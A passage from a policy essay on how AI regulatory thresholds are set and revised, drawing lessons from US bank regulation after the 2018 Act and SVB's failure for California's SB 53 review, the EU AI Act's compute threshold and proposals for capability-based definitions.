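An index for compute is much harder to design. If it is meant to follow capability, it has to assume a rate at which algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate are too far apart. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that halved every year would be 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, while one that fell fourfold every year would be about 1.6 × 10^24, an eighth as much. If the index is meant to follow the leading developers, it depends on figures that many of them keep secret. It could also exempt models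 that are no safer than before. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run, one developer's run of 10^28 FLOP would raise it to 10^27, and the law would no longer cover a rival's model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

Designation lets a regulator cover models that fall below a threshold, such as a dangerous model trained with little compute. It also makes a higher threshold less valuable to a company, because the regulator can still designate that company. The company can instead challenge its designation in court, as MetLife did. The bigger difficulty is that a regulator needs information about a firm to designate it, and firms below the threshold report the least.

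### What bank regulators did with their discretion

The 2018 Act left the Federal Reserve two ways to protect the public from banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. The Fed could apply strict duties to the whole class, but in its 2019 rule it mostly chose light ones. It could also apply any section 165 standard to a single bank by order, which amounts to designation, but it did not use that power on SVB. Giving a regulator discretion is therefore not enough to protect the public.

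After SVB failed, the same discretion let regulators try to tighten the rules without a vote in Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Katie Porter introduced a bill in March 2023 to repeal the part of the 2018 Act that raised the threshold, but Congress did not pass it. President Biden instead urged the regulators to bring back liquidity rules, yearly stress tests and resolution plans for banks above $100 billion, and to apply them sooner after a bank grew past that size.

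In July 2023 the banking agencies proposed that all banks with at least $100 billion in assets should count unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital. The proposal was part of a much larger package of capital rules, which banks campaigned hard against. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said he would drop most of the package for banks below $250 billion but keep the part on unrealised losses. The agencies had not finished the rule when he gave up the post in February 2025. Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal, took over the post that June.

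The Fed then moved in the other direction. In October 2025 Bowman told staff that the Fed's supervision division would shrink by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. In 2024 the FDIC had required fuller resolution plans from insured banks above $100 billion, but in 2025 it waived parts of them. In November 2025 it raised several of its own thresholds, mainly for smaller banks' audits and reports, and tied them to inflation. It made these changes by rule, so indexing does not always need an Act of Congress.

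Agency leaders changed what they wanted from banks above the main statutory thresholds, even though the thresholds themselves stayed the same. If an agency could change an AI threshold, its decisions would probably shift in the same way. After each election, companies could ask again for relief, and people who want stricter rules could ask again for those. Statutes change less often, so whoever wins a change in one keeps the benefit for longer.

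### California's yearly review

California's Legislature has kept the decision for itself. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the department cannot change any number on its own.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, an online copy of the provision, lists what the department must take into account:

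- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell in advance, ideally before training, that the law will apply
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can check the answer.

Several of these criteria favour a plain number over a judgement about capability. None of them directly addresses whether the developers that a higher threshold would exempt could cause a catastrophe. The department could still consider this, because it must assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes, but the Legislature did not require it to.

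Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about what the review is for. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents it as a response to "scope creep", in which the law covers more developers as compute grows. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, connects it with the problem of the law covering too few models. It notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time were below the threshold, even though US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also warns that better algorithms could put more capable models below 10^26 FLOP.

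The wording of the statute fits Orrick's reading better. The department must aim for a definition that covers models "at the frontier", which suggests raising the compute threshold as the leading models grow. If the best models use about 10^27 FLOP, the department could justify a threshold near that figure under its instructions. On revenue, it must aim to cover "well-resourced" developers, which gives it good grounds to recommend a test based on spending. Such a test would cover a laboratory that has raised $5 billion and sold nothing.

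The instruction on federal law could matter most. If the federal government adopts its own definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the state law's purposes allow. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. A company that persuaded the official to raise it could then cite the federal figure to argue for a higher threshold in California, if the state still needed its own.

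The California Department of Technology accepted comments through an online form until the end of May 2026 and told people that it might publish them with their names. Its page for the review has no submissions or recommendations. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks reports owed to the Legislature, lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and shows no filing. Publishing the comments before legislators vote would be an easy improvement, because everyone could then see which companies had asked for which threshold.

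Meanwhile, California may make the duties above the thresholds much heavier. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked for advice on placing independent verifiers inside large developers, checking their safety reports, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the range of incidents they must report. He did not ask about the thresholds. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report that followed in November, which recommends state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's life, and powers to shut a model down in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its successors.

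The summary gives no new compute or revenue figure, and "all AI companies" cannot sensibly mean every business that sells a chatbot, so legislators would have to decide which companies the new duties cover. The more those duties cost, the more a company would gain from staying exempt, so legislators who consider the report in 2027 should look at the thresholds and the duties together. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years.

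*Trust but Verify* also describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. If it is, raising a threshold would deprive the state of some of the evidence it would need to tell whether the increase was a mistake, because newly exempt developers would no longer send it risk summaries.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has delegated more. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that it writes itself. The European Parliament and the governments in the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either blocks the change. Otherwise, it takes effect without a new law.

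The Commission can move the number up or down, unlike the official in the FRONTIER Act. Most of the reported pressure so far has been to raise it. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about the dangers of AI, also supported a revision. As with the $50 billion bank threshold, people with quite different motives agreed that the old number was wrong, but their agreement does not show what the new one should be.

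As of 27 July 2026, the Commission had not changed the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even though legislators had just amended other parts of the Act. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

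So the power to act quickly has not led to quick action. Delay has some advantages, since companies can plan around a number that doesn't change. But "shall" is a weaker requirement than it looks, because the body that must act also decides whether a change is necessary. A fixed review date would help. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

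The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data quality, test results and number of users. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This would let it respond to a small model that becomes dangerous when it runs as an agent, a danger no compute threshold can detect. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, according to the text on law firm Hannes Snellman's site, so outsiders can see which ones it has left out.

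Staffing may limit the power more than the law does. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models began on 2 August 2026, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people. If the forecast of 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028 is right, a unit that size would have about three to nine models per person before it looked at any below the threshold. A higher threshold could make designation work better if the staff it freed looked for dangerous small models. The Fed's experience after 2018 suggests that this doesn't happen unless somebody plans for it.

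### A definition based on capability

The Center for Data Innovation proposes replacing the fixed number with a definition based on the capabilities that make catastrophes possible. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to write and regularly update the definition in consultation with the private sector. A single federal definition would also stop the state and European ones from drifting further apart.

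A threshold based on tests of what a model can do would deal with obsolescence better than any compute figure. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be covered whether training it took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. But lobbyists would then argue about which tests count, how hard the testers must try, and what score is dangerous, instead of about the number. Few legislators or journalists could follow that argument, whereas the change in the bank threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion was easy to understand. The companies subject to the tests would also be the ones that know most about them.

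Capability tests come too late to govern training, so a workable version would probably keep a compute threshold as the first filter and use tests to cover dangerous models below it or exempt harmless ones above it. Europe's combination of designation and rebuttal already comes close to this.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes another option, which is to cover models until regulators understand them. American chemicals law works somewhat like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and a company needs permission to make anything that isn't on it. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to supply evidence about their models instead of lobbying for a higher threshold. But regulators can understand a model well and still find it dangerous, so the law would need separate rules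 for known risks.

### Which safeguards would have changed the outcome in 2018?

Several safeguards could make an unjustified increase less likely or less harmful, and the banking case allows a rough test of each. The estimates in the table are based on the Federal Reserve's and its inspector general's findings about SVB. None of them shows that a safeguard would have saved the bank.

| Safeguard | Effect on the 2018 and 2019 changes | Effect on SVB |
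|---|---|---|
| A published risk finding before any increase | Harder to justify going beyond $100 billion | Little, since SVB was below $100 billion |
| Tiers instead of one threshold | None, because Congress and the Fed already used tiers | None, unless a tier had depended on uninsured deposits |
| Duties that lapse only when a regulator replaces them | Old duties kept until the end of 2019 | A few months of extra duties in 2019 |
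| Indexing to GDP from 2010, in place of the 2018 increase | A threshold of about $69 billion in 2018 | Enhanced supervision from about 2020, a year earlier |
| Shorter transition periods | The same thresholds, with duties starting sooner | Liquidity stress tests from late 2021 instead of July 2022 |

Requiring a finding about risk would have helped most with the release of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, which is the part of the increase that lobbying best explains. Congress would have needed a reason to release them, and independent opinion on that was divided. The requirement would not have kept SVB under the old rules, because the best evidence at the time supported releasing banks of its size. A finding also does not guarantee good judgement. The Fed published its reasons in 2019, and one was that banks in SVB's category had relatively stable funding.

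For AI, a finding would be more useful if the law said what it must contain. Before an agency raised a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the law could require it to list the models it would exempt, report how they performed on tests of dangerous abilities, and say what information the government would no longer receive. The agency should have to provide similar evidence before lowering the threshold, explaining why the newly covered models needed attention. Requiring evidence only for increases would favour caution, which is defensible given the possible harms, but companies could fairly object.

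Tiers make the jump in duties at a threshold smaller, so there is less reason to fight over it. Their effect on safety depends on how regulators sort firms into them. The Fed used five indicators, and none counted ordinary deposits above the insurance limit. SVB had about $157 billion of these uninsured deposits, judging by the share of deposits that customers tried to withdraw in March 2023. If the Fed had added uninsured deposits as an indicator with its usual $75 billion limit, SVB would have moved up to Category III. Most Category III banks had to meet 85 percent of the full liquidity requirement, and SVB would have met about 73 percent in September 2022.

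That suggestion benefits from hindsight, since few people were worried about uninsured deposits in 2019. More generally, a regulator should be able to add an indicator when it learns of a new risk. AI laws with only compute and revenue tests don't allow this. A regulator might want to add spending on AI development, the number of users, or how much a developer relies on its own models to do research.

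The third safeguard is to keep a duty in force until a regulator has replaced it. Congress did the reverse for banks below $100 billion, whose duties ended the day the President signed the Act. SB 1047 had this safeguard for its compute threshold, which would have stayed in force if the agency had failed to set a new one by 2027. A federal law that overrides state laws could do the same by ending state duties only when the federal duties begin.

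If a law requires an agency to replace any duty it removes, the wording of that requirement matters. In 2019 the banking agencies abolished the $10 billion foreign-exposure test, which would have brought SVB under the full liquidity rule. Under a loosely worded requirement, they could have said that the new $75 billion test for cross-border activity replaced it. A stricter wording would make the agency show that the new duty covers the same risk for the same firms. The 2019 change would not have met that requirement, but the stricter wording would also have made honest simplification harder.

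Shorter transition periods look like the change that would have helped SVB most, although they are separate from where Congress set the threshold. SVB repeatedly failed its liquidity stress tests once it had to run them, but by July 2022 its bonds had already lost much of their value. If it had been required to start the tests within a few months of crossing $100 billion, it would have started in late 2021, before interest rates rose, when it could still have sold bonds without losing much. It might have passed then, though, because deposits were still pouring in. An earlier stress test by the Fed would have mattered less, since the 2022 scenario assumed falling interest rates.

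AI legislators can copy this without resolving disputes over where to set thresholds. They could judge a developer's size by its revenue in the most recent four quarters instead of the last calendar year, and give a new large developer 90 days to publish its framework. A company that has just trained a model above 10^26 FLOP can clearly hire skilled people, so it probably doesn't need longer.

None of the five would have reversed the change that probably did SVB the most harm. In July 2018 the Fed raised the minimum size for its large-bank supervision group, though Congress had not required it to. A regulator could guard against this kind of harm by making and explaining a separate decision each time it reuses a legal threshold for another purpose, such as assigning staff. It could also watch any firm growing very fast more closely, whatever its size.

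### Can a legislature protect a threshold at all?

No legislature can bind its successor. If Congress required a risk finding before any increase in an AI threshold, a later Congress could ignore the requirement by passing a law that raised the threshold. But safeguards in a statute still constrain agencies, which can do a great deal of damage on their own, as the liquidity rules for mid-sized banks showed.

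A safeguard can only inform and delay a determined legislature, and in 2018 neither was enough. The Congressional Budget Office told members that bank failures would become slightly more likely, and the Joint Economic Committee's Democrats named SVB, but the bill passed with votes from both parties. A yearly report like California's might do better because it arrives whether or not a company is asking for something, which would give legislators an independent figure to compare with the lobbyists' proposal. If the department recommended a small increase and the Legislature adopted a fivefold one, someone would have to explain the difference.

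The second objection is that a low threshold is more likely to be repealed if nobody can adjust it. The history of the $50 billion threshold gives this some support, because the Fed could not make even the modest correction that Tarullo wanted, and the eventual bill went much further. The answer is to keep the requirements inexpensive for firms just above a low threshold. A start-up that has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents has little reason to hire a lobbyist. If it also had to pay for a yearly audit and resident inspectors, it would have good reason to hire one, and a sympathetic case to make.

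Giving an agency the power to make limited corrections would reduce the pressure further. A statute could, for example, let the agency raise or lower the compute threshold by up to a factor of three in a year and leave larger changes to legislators. That would be enough to keep pace with typical estimates of algorithmic progress, but it would not let the agency raise the threshold fivefold in one step, as Congress did with the bank threshold.

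California legislators can undo what earlier legislators did, but they cannot amend a law passed by ballot initiative without voters' approval unless the initiative allows it. The privacy initiative that Californians approved in 2020 allows amendments, but only ones that further its purpose. An AI initiative could use the same kind of limit to protect the duty to publish evidence before any change to the threshold. It would be unwise to protect the number itself, because voters would then have to correct it every time the technology changed.
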